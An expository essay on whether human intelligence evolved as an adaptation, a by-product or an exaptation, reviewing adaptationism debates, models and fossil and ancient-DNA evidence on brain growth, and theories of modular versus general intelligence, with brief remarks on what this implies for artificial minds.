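# Human intelligence as an evolved adaptation, and its limits as a model for artificial minds

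## What does it mean to call intelligence an adaptation?

Human intelligence is the capacity to learn, reason, plan and solve problems, including problems nobody has met before. Few biologists or psychologists dispute that it evolved. Calling it an adaptation is a narrower claim, that people have it because it did a particular job for their ancestors and so helped them to reproduce. It might instead be a by-product of another trait that selection favoured, or have evolved for one job and now do another. The answer affects how psychologists explain the strengths and weaknesses of human thought, and writers on artificial intelligence also rely on it when they argue about what machines could do.

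### Natural selection

Natural selection is a difference in reproduction within a population. Animals of one species vary, parents pass some of this variation to their offspring, and some inherited variants leave more descendants than others. The biologist Futuyma (2004) defines selection as a consistent difference in the rate of increase of different genotypes, or genetic make-ups. The difference must be consistent because a variant can do better in a single year by chance.

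A variant can spread even if it makes only a small difference to how many offspring its carriers leave. If one animal in a thousand carries the variant, offspring inherit it from a single parent, and carriers leave 1 per cent more offspring than the rest, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. It then takes a little under 1,400 generations for the ratio to grow about a millionfold, from 1:999 to 999:1. Strong selection works much faster. Bergstrom describes a case in a textbook chapter in which researchers, after a drought, compared plants descended from 1997 parents with plants descended from 2004 parents. The later line flowered earlier on average, as the researchers had predicted.

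A variant spreads if it does better than the alternatives in the population at the time. It doesn't have to be the best possible design, and often it isn't. Buss, Haselton and colleagues (1998) give the main reasons in *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels*. Selection is slow, so a design can lag behind a change in conditions. The variation that a better design would need may also be missing. Dairy farmers, for example, would like cows that bear mostly daughters, but every attempt to breed them has failed. Every trait also has drawbacks and has to work alongside the others. For instance, a pelvis wide enough for childbirth is not the best pelvis for running.

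The most important reason for what follows is that selection can get stuck at a local optimum. A better design may exist, but selection will not reach it if every route passes through intermediate forms that reproduce less well. An engineer can scrap a design and start again, whereas selection can only modify what already works. The human retina, for example, is inside out, because its nerve fibres lie in front of the cells that detect light. *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, a chapter of the biologist Williams's 1966 book, counts this among the errors in the organisation of the human body, along with the crossing of the airway and the food passage, and points out that these errors have a history but no function. So when biologists call a trait optimal, they usually mean locally optimal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* explains as better than any alternative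 that would not require redefining the organism.

### Adaptations, by-products and exaptations

The eye is the standard example of an adaptation, a trait that exists because it helped ancestors reproduce by doing a particular job. A by-product is a trait that exists only because it comes with another trait that was selected. Buss and colleagues give the whiteness of bones as an example. Bones contain a lot of calcium, presumably because it makes them strong, and calcium also makes them white. Similarly, blood is red because of haemoglobin, the iron-bearing protein that carries oxygen, and nobody supposes that the colour itself helped our ancestors reproduce.

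An exaptation is a trait that now does a useful job other than the one it was selected for. The palaeontologists Gould and Vrba introduced the term in *Exaptation* (1982), and their main example is the feather. On a common account, feathers first kept animals warm and only later served for flight. Gould and Vrba did not insist that this account was true, but they said that finding a small running dinosaur, ancestral to birds and covered in feathers, would settle the matter. Live Science's *Exaptation* reports that the earliest feathers did belong to dinosaurs that could not fly. Gould and Vrba also applied the term to by-products that later became useful, which they thought were the more neglected kind of exaptation.

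The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that the word "exaptation" adds nothing, because every adaptation, if traced back far enough, developed from something that had a different use or none. Buss and colleagues concede that the difference is one of degree but keep the word. Knowing that feathers began as insulation helps to explain features of feathers that don't aid flight. Once a trait has a new use, selection usually goes on to reshape it for that use. For this reason, Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, treat adaptation as a process in stages, in which the later use of feathers in flight is as relevant as warmth to explaining why feathers are so common. A complex trait like intelligence could easily be a mixture of an old by-product and several later adaptations that built on it.

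The ancestral environment of a trait is the set of past conditions under which that trait was selected. Buss and colleagues stress that it is a statistical summary of many pressures over a long period, and that each trait has its own. But they also write of people burdened with a Stone Age brain, which is imprecise by their own definition. Primate colour vision, for example, is tens of millions of years older than the first stone tools.

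A trait can give poor results when present conditions differ from those in which it was selected. This is called mismatch. A hedgehog rolls into a ball when danger approaches, which works against many predators but not against cars. In Williams's human example, a taste for the sweetest fruit available once led people to ripe, nourishing food, but now leads many people to eat more candy than fruit.

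### How biologists test for adaptation

Williams warned that a trait's benefit should not count as evidence of adaptation unless something about the trait shows that selection built it to produce that benefit. Later writers on all sides have taken up this warning. In his best-known example, which Dawkins retells, a fox that runs repeatedly along its own tracks flattens the snow, making each journey easier than the last. But the fox's paws are not adapted for flattening snow, since any animal with feet and weight would flatten it too.

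So biologists look for a fit between structure and job that is too close to be an accident. Williams uses the example of the eye, borrowing a description from William Paley, a theologian who wrote before Darwin. The eye's lenses are transparent, though most of the body is opaque, and the dark membrane behind them is at the one distance where they form a sharp image. These features are very unlikely to have come together by chance. *Evaluating evidence of psychological adaptation* (Schmitt and Pilcher, 2004) lists the usual signs of such special design: efficiency, complexity, specialisation, and presence in all members of the species. Intelligence is hard to judge by these signs because the more kinds of problem a capacity can solve, the less tightly it fits any one of them. A critic can always say that intelligence is useful in general and that its original job is unknown.

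An organ's energy use gives a different kind of evidence. Organs that no longer provide enough benefit to justify the energy they use tend to shrink, because selection stops weeding out the mutations that damage them. Pearlfishes, which shelter inside sea cucumbers, have reduced eyes and have lost their tail fins. An organ that persists or grows despite using a lot of energy has therefore probably been useful. The human brain uses a lot of energy, so this is evidence that it is an adaptation, but it doesn't show what the brain did that was useful.

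Selection requires heritable variation, so any adaptation must once have differed between individuals and run in families. But finding that a trait is heritable today shows only that selection could act on it now, not that selection built it. A very successful adaptation may show almost no heritable variation, because one variant has replaced all the others. For example, genes build the human eye, yet hardly any of the variation in how many eyes people have is genetic.

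Comparing species can rule out an adaptive explanation for a trait. Sutures, the open joints between a young mammal's skull bones, let the head squeeze through the birth canal. Darwin noticed that young birds and reptiles have them too, though they only have to climb out of a broken egg. He concluded that sutures came from the laws of growth and that mammals later took advantage of them. Gould and Vrba use this case to show that a trait can be vital to a function without being an adaptation for it.

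When comparing species, related ones may share a trait because a common ancestor had it, so ten such species are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Human intelligence is even harder to study by comparison, because only one living species has it in its full form. Bouchard (2014), in *Genes, Evolution and Intelligence*, argues that many species have a heritable general factor of intelligence related to brain size. If so, researchers have more species to compare, though only for lesser degrees of the trait.

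### The dispute over adaptationism

Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm*, accused their fellow biologists of skipping these tests. Spandrels are the tapering spaces left where rounded arches meet beneath a dome. Mosaics fill the spandrels of the basilica of San Marco in Venice so well that a visitor might think the builders made the spaces for them, but setting a dome on arches always creates such spaces. Gould and Lewontin argued that biologists divide an organism into separate traits and invent a story about how each is useful. If a trait falls short of the best design, biologists attribute this to a trade-off with another useful trait, so even the failures become evidence of adaptation. The title refers to Voltaire's character Pangloss, who thinks that everything is for the best. In *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould later described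 the target as the idea that selection accounts for everything in the form of organisms, and he did not object to natural selection itself.

In a 1991 article, Gould extended the argument to the mind. He proposed that religion, reading, writing, the fine arts, commerce and war are by-products of a large brain, and that by-products outweigh adaptations among the things psychologists care about. The strongest part of the reply by Buss and colleagues holds Gould to his own standard. Calling religion an exaptation is also telling a story about the past, so anyone who does so must explain which earlier trait religion grew from, what process put that trait to new use, and what biological function, if any, religion then served. Gould gave no such account. Buss and colleagues also argue that reading and writing are too recent for natural selection to have co-opted anything for them. People invented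 both using minds they already had, much as they use hands to grip tennis racquets.

Buss and colleagues also cite thirty findings about people that came from thinking about adaptation, and say that they could not find one that came from thinking about exaptations or spandrels. This record gives less support than it seems to, because most of the thirty findings concern mating and family life, and none concerns the general capacity to solve new problems. A good record of discovery also supports the view that looking for adaptation first is an efficient way to do research, while Gould attacked the view that selection explains most traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that either view could be true without the other, and separates both from a third view, that explaining adaptations is the central goal of evolutionary biology. The philosopher Downes (2015), in *Evolutionary Psychology,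 Adaptation and Design*, argues that evolutionary psychologists mostly hold something close to this third view, and that it makes a poor organising principle for research on human behaviour.

Little evidence exists that would settle the first view. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist Steven Orzack proposed testing it trait by trait, comparing a model that contains only selection with one that also includes chance or constraints on development. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they searched the literature and found four published analyses with the information needed for such a test.

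The two camps are closer on the brain than their tone suggests. Gould and Vrba accept that selection built it for some complex set of functions, and add that most of what it now does to help people survive is exaptation. Buss and colleagues accept that by-products exist and that adaptations are far from perfect. They still disagree about how much of what the brain does was selected for, and about whether general intelligence is one of those selected functions or a side effect.

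### Three things called intelligence

"Intelligence" can refer to a capacity that people share, to differences between people, or to how well someone performs a given task. These can have different evolutionary explanations.

Nearly all people can learn a language, plan for next week and figure out how an unfamiliar tool works, and no other animal does these things to the same degree. People who ask whether human intelligence is an adaptation normally mean this shared capacity. The answer depends on whether individuals in ancestral populations who had more of it than others left more descendants because of it.

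Explaining why humans have intelligence does not explain why people living today differ in it, just as explaining why people have hearts does not explain why one person's heart is stronger than another's. The g factor, the statistical factor that accounts for the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others, measures such differences. The shared capacity might be an adaptation while the differences come mostly from harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed, from upbringing and health, or from trade-offs with other traits. Conversely, a capacity that began as a by-product might vary in ways that selection is acting on now. The heritability of test scores does not show which of these possibilities is right, for the reason given above.

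Performance on a particular task often needs no special evolutionary explanation. Skill at algebra comes from an evolved brain, schooling, practice and a motive, not from selection for algebra. Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who proposed natural selection independently of each other, disagreed about whether it could explain the human brain. Wallace held that people in what he called savage societies had brains equal to those of Europeans but did not use most of their powers. He argued that selection could not have built such a brain, because it can build only for immediate use. According to Gould and Vrba, Darwin recognised that a brain built by selection for some purposes can, because of its intricate structure, do many other things. Wallace had wrongly inferred that because particular performances were not selected for, the capacity behind them was not either.

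### Two inferences about machines

Two arguments about artificial minds start from the origin of human intelligence. The argument to feasibility is that evolution produced intelligence without foresight or any understanding of what it was making, so engineers, who have some of both, can produce it too. The argument to limits is that because human intelligence is an adaptation, we can learn from it how far machines can go.

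Only the argument about limits depends on intelligence being an adaptation. A mind that arose as a by-product would show equally well that physical processes can make one. The feasibility argument depends on how hard that mind was to make and whether engineers can do something comparable. The argument about limits also requires an inference from what selection could achieve with the materials it had to what any process could achieve. The inverted retina is a reason to be careful with that inference, since a camera doesn't need to copy it.

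## Was the human brain selected for intelligence?

Brain size tripled in the human lineage over about four million years. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, the braincase of *Australopithecus*, an early member of the lineage, held about 450 cubic centimetres, much the same as a great ape's. Those of modern humans and Neanderthals hold 1,350 to 1,500. But *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, stood about a metre tall and had a brain of only about 430 cubic centimetres. It still made sophisticated tools, so brain volume is only a rough guide to intelligence.

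Bodies grew too, but not nearly enough to explain the increase in brain size. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles note in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) that *Australopithecus* had a brain about twice as large as expected for an animal of its size, and that modern humans have brains more than five times as large as expected. Since brains use a lot of energy, the growth was probably useful somehow, but selection may have acted either on the brain itself or on something that came with it.

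### Growth within species

Palaeontologists have long disagreed about whether brains grew gradually within each species or in bursts when new species appeared. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) uses the braincase volumes of 285 fossil hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, covering about seven million years. For each individual, it separates the average date of the species from how much earlier or later than that average the individual lived. If brains grew mainly when new species replaced old ones, later species should have bigger brains for their body size, whereas if brains grew gradually, later individuals should have bigger brains than earlier members of their own species.

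The data fitted gradual growth within species, with later members having larger brains than earlier ones. Differences in brain size between species followed body mass, and neither the date of a species nor the number of branchings in its ancestry explained significantly more. Growth was also faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2019) had already reported acceleration from a comparison between species, but in that comparison a model with both acceleration and a steady upward trend did only slightly better than one with acceleration alone.

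Fossils are scarce, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. Of the 285 individuals, 184 had no estimate of body mass, so for each of them Püschel and colleagues drew a value at random from the range known for the species. They repeated the analysis with 1,000 such datasets and 1,000 possible family trees, and the main results held. But for 13 of the 21 species, the trend is based on ten or fewer skulls.

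Natural selection works within populations, so if individuals with larger brains left more descendants, we would expect brain size to increase gradually within species. Püschel and colleagues think the acceleration fits a feedback process. For example, larger brains might have made a richer culture possible, and a richer culture might have made a large brain more useful. We can't tell from skulls alone whether this happened, or whether selection favored larger brains or some other trait that shares genes with brain size.

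### Ecological, social and cultural hypotheses

Most explanations of the brain's growth emphasise food, social life or culture. According to ecological hypotheses, food was hard to get, and individuals who were better at finding, remembering and processing it had more children. If so, brain size should correlate with diet and with how variable the environment is.

On social hypotheses, the hard part of life was dealing with other members of one's species. In some versions, the difficulty was mainly competition, because each gain in cunning makes rivals more dangerous and so favours still more cunning. In others, it was mainly cooperating and maintaining relationships. The usual prediction is that species living in larger groups should have larger brains. Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis (1998) rests on a correlation among primates between group size and the size of the neocortex, the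 brain's outer layer.

According to cultural hypotheses, the benefit came from learning what others already knew. The more a group knows, the more a good learner gains from belonging to it, so brain size should correlate with how often animals learn from one another. The ecological, social and cultural hypotheses are compatible, because a single activity, such as hunting in a group with weapons designed by earlier generations, can be ecological, social and cultural at once.

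Researchers usually test these ideas by looking for correlations across species. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles argue that such correlations cannot establish why the human brain grew. If species with larger groups have larger brains, living in groups might have favoured larger brains, but brains that had grown for other reasons might equally have allowed animals to live in larger groups. A third factor could also have caused both. Even a sound result about monkeys might not apply to humans, because whatever enlarged the human brain may have acted only in the human lineage. That lineage is effectively a single data point, and researchers cannot rerun its history with one condition changed.

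### A model of the growing brain

Researchers can, however, rerun a model of that history on a computer. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, González-Forero (2024) simulated a population of females who, for simplicity, reproduce without mates. Each female's body consists of her brain, the ovarian follicles close to releasing an egg, and everything else. Her energy budget at each age depends on her body size and her skill at obtaining food. Some of this energy maintains her existing tissue, and the rest goes into growth. Her genes determine how she divides the growth energy among the three kinds of tissue at each age.

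Part of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills, and in adults skill is proportional to brain size. A female uses these skills to obtain food alone, with a partner, in competition with another individual, or with a partner in competition with another pair. González-Forero sets the share of each situation and how quickly the benefits of learning level off. The more slowly they level off, the more an already skilled forager gains by learning more. They might level off slowly if her group had accumulated knowledge for her to draw on.

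Fertility is proportional to the mass of the follicles. The chance of surviving from one age to the next is constant, regardless of a female's brain, body or skill. Mutations slightly change how females divide their growth energy, and those that increase reproduction become more common.

Since only follicles affect reproduction directly, the evolution of brain size comes down to one equation. In simplified form:

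change in brain size = m × (c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₙsₙ)

Here m is the supply of new mutations, and 1 to n are ages. Each s is the strength of selection for more follicles at a given age. Each c is the genetic covariance between brain size and the number of follicles at that age, which is positive if mutations that enlarge the brain also tend to increase the number of follicles. No term represents an effect of the brain on reproduction, so if every c were zero, brain size would not evolve.

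In the simulations, c is negative for follicles early in life and positive later. A girl whose genes direct more energy to her brain has less energy for follicles while she is young. But she becomes more skilled, gets more food as an adult and can then support more follicles. Suppose, using invented numbers, that c is −1 in youth and 3 in adulthood, and that s is 1 in youth but 0.5 in adulthood because fewer females live that long. The products of c and s add up to −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the brain grows.

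The simulated brain grows from about 0.6 to about 1.3 kilograms, close to the size of a modern woman's brain, but only under certain conditions. A female must face 60 per cent of the challenges alone, while 30 per cent involve cooperation and 10 per cent involve competition between groups, and the benefits of learning must level off slowly. If each successful mutation takes 500 generations of 23 years to spread, this growth takes roughly three million years.

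The model's results favour a combination of ecology and culture. Competition between individuals starts arms races in brain size, but these do not sustain human-sized brains, which use too much energy. Cooperation makes brains smaller, because individuals can rely on their partners' skills and save energy. This is evidence against simple versions of the social hypotheses, though González-Forero did not model deception or the management of relationships in any detail. The support for culture is indirect, since the model represents culture only as learning that continues to bring benefits.

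The match with real brain sizes is weaker evidence than it looks. Of the model's 26 parameters, 13 come from measurements. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles report that most of the others were chosen by hand, and that three came from fitting the model to the adult brain and body sizes of the species in question. Other results are more impressive. The model yields a long childhood and an adolescence at mostly the right ages. It also reproduces the later, larger-brained species only if learning starts to bring benefits for longer at some point after *Homo erectus*, which is about when, judging by stone tools, knowledge began to accumulate over generations.

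The model also fits some of the evidence poorly. Simulated Neanderthals reach their full brain size within about 1.1 million years of the start, much earlier than the fossils indicate. Growth that levels off so early is also hard to reconcile with the acceleration that Püschel and colleagues found. The brain mass of the simulated ancestors of *Homo habilis* fluctuates between 400 grams and almost a kilogram. The outcome also depends on the starting point, and with some small-bodied ancestors the brain shrinks to nothing. González-Forero therefore claims to have shown why the human brain could have evolved, not why it did.

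### Is the brain a by-product in the model?

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles conclude from the equation that, in the model, the human brain is a spandrel, a by-product of selection for follicles. Finlay and colleagues had earlier suggested on other grounds that it might be one, but most commentators dismissed the idea because they thought such a complex, energy-intensive and unusual organ was unlikely to be a by-product.

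The conclusion depends on a distinction between direct and total selection. Direct selection on a trait is the difference the trait makes to reproduction when everything else stays the same. Total selection also counts the difference the trait makes by changing other traits. In the model, a female with a larger brain but the same number of follicles has no more offspring, so there is no direct selection for brain size. But a larger brain can help her get more food and so develop more follicles. Total selection therefore favours larger brains during the early part of the expansion and greater skill throughout.

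But a trait can be an adaptation even if it helps reproduction only indirectly. In a model with constant survival, there would be no direct selection for eyes either, and they would spread because animals that see well find more food. That wouldn't make eyes a by-product of ovaries. The whiteness of bones is a by-product because it adds nothing to their strength. The brain in the model increases fertility, through skill and food, so it looks like an adaptation for getting food.

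González-Forero and Gómez-Robles deny that the brain qualifies as an adaptation, even on a reading that counts indirect effects. By the end of the simulation, total selection on brain size has turned slightly negative, so a slightly smaller brain would be better. The smaller brain doesn't evolve because genes in the model control growth at each age rather than brain size itself. Adaptations don't have to be the best possible design, though, so this is not a good objection. A brain that is a little too large can still exist because of the food that large brains brought in.

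González-Forero also says that developmental constraints cause the brain's expansion, because a harder ecology or more rewarding learning changes only the covariances, not the direction of selection. This is mathematically correct, but the equations for development include the rule by which skill brings in food. González-Forero therefore counts as development what most biologists would call the benefit of being clever. If skill brought in no food, the brain would presumably be just tissue that uses a lot of energy, and the covariances would work against its expansion.

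The result also depends heavily on the assumption that survival is constant. If clever individuals were better at avoiding predators or finding water in a drought, the equation would need a term for the brain's own effect on reproduction. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles accept that a later version of the model could include such selection. They therefore assumed the absence of direct selection rather than discovering it in human ancestors.

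The model still shows that a brain can evolve to human size without any direct effect on survival or fertility, which Finlay's critics thought unlikely. It also undermines an earlier analysis, in which selection on brain size was thought to be necessary for the expansion. That conclusion depended on the assumption that selection on other traits didn't matter, but in González-Forero's simulations selection on another trait drives the whole expansion. There is also some evidence from living people, as geneticists have found associations between brain-related and fertility-related traits in both sexes.

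The model can't show whether selection favoured general intelligence. It represents skill as a single quantity used only to obtain food, so a narrow talent for digging up roots and a broad ability to solve new problems would look the same.

### Selection in the last ten thousand years

Ancient DNA gives a more direct view of selection, though only of recent selection. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 modern people. The main difficulty in such work is migration, because if farmers replace hunters, many gene variants become more or less common without any selection. So for each variant the researchers tested whether knowing when people lived helped predict which version they carried, after accounting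 for how closely everyone in the sample was related.

The genetic predictor of height seemed to have changed enormously over time, but the change was no longer significant after the correction. Hundreds of variants, many of them related to immunity, still showed strong evidence of selection, although selection for or against particular variants accounted for only about 2 per cent of all the change in their frequencies.

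Single variants have tiny effects on traits like test performance, so Akbari and colleagues used polygenic scores to study them. These scores sum many gene variants, each weighted by its statistical association with a trait in people living today. The average score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations per ten thousand years (standard error 0.12). The scores for household income and years of schooling rose too, by 1.12 and 0.63. Most of the rise took place before about 2,000 years ago, after which the trend moved towards zero.

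These are standard deviations of the score, not of intelligence. The score is based on associations found in modern industrial societies, and nobody knows how the same variants affected Bronze Age herders.

The rise itself is probably not an artefact of migration. The researchers repeated the analysis for years of schooling, where they had the most data, using associations from East Asian populations, which migration within Europe cannot have distorted. They still found the signal. Comparisons within families pointed the same way, though more weakly.

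What selection favoured is much less clear. Akbari and colleagues warn that intelligence tests, schooling and household income would have meant nothing in societies without writing. They split the schooling score into a cognitive and a non-cognitive part, and both had risen, with no significant difference between them. The variants behind these scores also overlap heavily with variants that lower body fat and other risk factors for diabetes, which selection seems to have favoured over the same period. So selection may have acted on metabolism and changed the intelligence score as a side effect. A change in a trait's genetic predictor therefore doesn't show that selection acted on the trait, and González-Forero's model raises the same problem for brain size.

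The variants associated with brain volume showed no sign of selection. They partly overlap with the variants for schooling, so they might have shown some if larger brains had caused the rise. The direction of selection can also change. In Iceland over the past century, people with higher genetic scores for schooling have had fewer children on average, and the average score has fallen.

None of this can explain where human intelligence came from. Ten thousand years is a quarter of 1 per cent of the four million over which the brain expanded. Ten thousand years ago, people already lived on every continent except Antarctica, and they could all talk, plan and learn from one another. A later change within one region cannot explain a capacity that people everywhere share. The geneticist David Reich, the study's senior author, says in the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural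 selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* that the most important period of human evolution was one to two million years ago, and that ancient DNA can't be used to study it.

The study also gives no basis for comparing groups. It followed one region through time and did not measure selection anywhere else. Reich expects future work to find similar pressures on some of the same traits elsewhere. Polygenic scores are also unreliable for comparing populations. Their weights come mostly from data on people of European ancestry, and the scores predict less well in other groups, partly because neighbouring variants are correlated differently in different populations. Two groups can therefore differ in their average score without differing in the trait. The Broad Institute summary states that the results do not mean Europeans evolved to be smarter.

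### Intelligence and the survival of species

All of this assumes that intelligence benefited those who had it. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues that its value over evolutionary time is unproven, and that people should therefore be more cautious about building machines with general intelligence. He measures success by how long a lineage lasts. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years and cyanobacteria for over two billion, both without anything like general intelligence.

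Klotz adds evidence from mass extinctions. After the asteroid impact that killed the large dinosaurs, the survivors tended to be small animals that ate many kinds of food or lived in burrows or water. Palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped, and mammals' brains grew larger only afterwards. Large brains may even endanger a species. Among living mammals, species with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, smaller litters and later weaning. Finally, Klotz points out that only humans have invented ways to wipe themselves out, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. He thinks this danger comes from general intelligence itself, so that even a machine with the right goals would carry it.

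Some of these comparisons are unfair. Horseshoe crabs are a group of related species, while *Homo sapiens* is a single young species. Klotz also acknowledges a bias in choosing groups that are still alive, which leaves out all the unintelligent lineages that died out. He grants that no species clever enough to deflect an asteroid has ever faced one, so we can learn little from past extinctions about intelligence of the human kind. The worry about dangerous inventions is more serious, but it doesn't depend on the fossil record.

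Intelligence could still be an adaptation even if Klotz is right about species. Selection acts on differences within a population, so a trait can spread by helping the individuals who have it while making the whole species more likely to die out. Klotz also draws this distinction, and he cites a finding that birds with relatively larger brains are less likely to die in a given period. That finding is also a reason to doubt González-Forero's assumption that survival does not depend on the brain.

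The growth of the whole human population also doesn't show that its more intelligent members had more children than the rest. Intelligence surely had a lot to do with that growth, from perhaps a few hundred thousand people 70,000 years ago to more than eight billion now.

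## Is general intelligence one adaptation, many, or a by-product?

A larger brain could have given our ancestors one general ability or many special ones, and we can't tell which from skulls. People could also have learned much of their reasoning from one another. The dispute is easy to confuse because psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean both the shared capacity to solve new problems and the g factor.

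### A mind made of specialised mechanisms

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argue that the mind consists mostly of domain-specific mechanisms, each specialised for one class of problem, such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. Psychologists often call these mechanisms modules. On the philosopher Jerry Fodor's strict definition, a module is fast and automatic, takes one kind of input and does not use what the rest of the mind knows. Optical illusions are the standard example, since you can measure two lines, find that they are equal, and still see one as longer.

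Cosmides and Tooby's main argument is that a purely general learner could not learn how to behave in time. Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, accept this part of their case. The number of possible plans multiplies with every step. With ten options at each step, there are ten billion plans of ten steps, and an animal that tried one plan a second would need more than 300 years to get through them. A learner with no built-in goals would also have no way to tell which plans had worked.

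Inherited mechanisms avoid this search because selection has in effect already done it over many generations. For example, many animals readily learn to connect a taste, but not a sound, with later nausea, so they need fewer dangerous trials to learn which foods to avoid.

The argument shows that a learner needs guidance, but the guidance doesn't have to be a separate mechanism for every problem. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) lists several simpler kinds. Human infants prefer to look at faces, which directs their attention without determining what they conclude. Young animals follow their mothers and copy adults, who have survived so long that at least some of what they do must work.

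Modules are also hard to identify, because speed and ease are poor evidence that an ability evolved for its present job. Experienced chess players see good moves quickly and without effort, yet nobody thinks that selection built a mechanism for chess. Burkart and colleagues call such practised skills secondary modules, to distinguish them from evolved primary modules. Chimpanzees from tool-using communities automatically see a stick as a possible tool, but genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities do not.

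The main objection to an entirely modular mind is that people solve problems none of their ancestors faced. *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Kanazawa, 2004) quotes Cosmides and Tooby's answer, which distinguishes dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems, from improvisational intelligence, which deals with new ones. They think improvisation becomes possible when many specialised mechanisms are bundled together and people can activate a mechanism by imagining a situation that isn't there. Kanazawa complains that they never explain how the bundling works. He also points out that their account would make general intelligence an exaptation, which he finds unlikely for so important an ability. But importance today is no evidence of what selection favoured in the past.

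### Selection for solving new problems

Chiappe and MacDonald think that selection favoured general problem solving directly, because the environment kept changing. Pollen from Europe shows that over the past million years dense, moist forest and cold, dry steppe replaced each other repeatedly, and that some climatic shifts took only decades. An inherited solution to the problems of the forest is little use on the steppe, so an animal that can work out a new solution does better. The largest increases in human brain size also coincided with the largest swings in climate. This correlation is suggestive, but it comes from a single lineage, and for most of the past million years our ancestors lived in Africa, not Europe.

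They argue that motivation narrows the ten billion plans. A hungry child doesn't consider everything it could do. It looks for things that might end the hunger, and it knows it has succeeded when the hunger stops. Selection can therefore fix the goal and leave the means open. The child may cry for its mother, copy a sibling or devise a plan, and any mechanism that gets it fed is useful.

Ravens also show this sort of flexibility. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string. To get it, a raven had to pull up a loop of string with its beak, hold the loop down with a foot and repeat this several times. Some ravens did it soon after they first saw the string, without gradual trial and error. Each movement may be innate, but nothing in the history of ravens would have selected for that sequence.

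Kanazawa also thinks that general intelligence is an adaptation to novelty, but he starts from nearly the opposite picture of the past. He describes the ice ages as a period of extraordinary stability, in which people hunted and gathered on the African savanna for generation after generation. Evolved preferences solved most of their problems. For example, they liked the taste of foods that were good for them. Something new happened only occasionally, such as a fire started by lightning, a severe drought or a flash flood that cut someone off from the group. He argues that general intelligence evolved to deal with these events, as one more specialised mechanism, whose domain was novelty. In his view, it matters so much now because almost everything around us is new.

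This theory predicts that people with high test scores will do better at evolutionarily new problems, but no better at old ones such as finding a mate. But Burkart and colleagues cite a 2011 finding that general intelligence also predicted how well people reasoned about evolutionarily familiar situations. Kanazawa's examples of new problems are also odd, because fires, droughts and floods must have happened repeatedly on the savanna, and he says himself that people would eventually evolve a dedicated mechanism for a problem that kept recurring.

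Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, has a more basic objection to Kanazawa and to Chiappe and MacDonald. Selection builds complex traits only in response to conditions that recur over many generations, and a new problem by definition has not occurred before. He thinks anyone who says new problems came up "frequently enough" is calling them both recurrent and non-recurrent.

I don't think there is a contradiction here, since every new problem can be different while the need to deal with new problems recurs.

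The immune system is an adaptation for handling new problems. Many germs are new, so nobody can inherit an antibody for each one. Instead, the body makes an enormous variety of antibodies, partly at random, and then makes more of those that fit. This works only because all germs carry foreign molecules that antibodies can bind to. Koenigshofer is right that a mechanism for new problems must likewise exploit something those problems share.

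### Mechanisms for cause and similarity

Koenigshofer argues that general intelligence emerges from the combination of mechanisms that detect abstract relations such as similarity, covariation (which things tend to occur together) and cause. Selection could build these mechanisms because the relations have held for as long as there have been animals. They apply in situations as different as a fire and a flooded river. Someone who grasps that dry brush feeds a fire can stop it by clearing the brush, and someone who has seen one log float can expect a similar log to float too.

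This at least partly fills the gap that Kanazawa found in Cosmides and Tooby's account, because mechanisms for cause and similarity would apply to almost anything. But that makes it strange to call them specialised, since most psychologists would call a mechanism general if it handles causes among foods, tools and people alike. Chiappe and MacDonald, whom Koenigshofer criticises at length, also give a central place to reasoning by analogy, so some of the disagreement is about words. Koenigshofer's account also doesn't explain why only humans became so good at solving new problems, when many other animals learn that one event predicts another and live in the same world of causes.

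### Intelligence learned from other people

Culture is one possible reason for the difference. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans succeed mainly because groups accumulate knowledge that no individual could work out alone. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further, arguing that people learn from others both what to think and some of the mechanisms they think with, which she calls cognitive gadgets. Her main example is reading. Skilled readers process print quickly and automatically using specialised brain circuits, yet writing is too recent for those circuits to have evolved for reading. Heyes thinks that imitation and the ability to understand other minds may develop in a similar way.

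Burkart and colleagues extend the cultural hypothesis about brain size to general intelligence. The benefits of general intelligence don't reliably outweigh the energy it uses, because a clever animal may never discover anything useful on its own. An animal that learns from others is much more likely to acquire useful skills, so selection favours larger brains more readily in species with many chances to learn from others. Across birds and primates, species that innovate more also tend to learn more from one another and have larger brains.

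One experiment compared 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans with 105 children aged about two. The children did no better than the chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantity and physical causes, but much better on social tasks, such as learning from a demonstration. We would expect this result if the human advantage begins with learning from others. But it would also fit a set of evolved mechanisms specialised for social life, so it doesn't distinguish Heyes's view from Cosmides and Tooby's.

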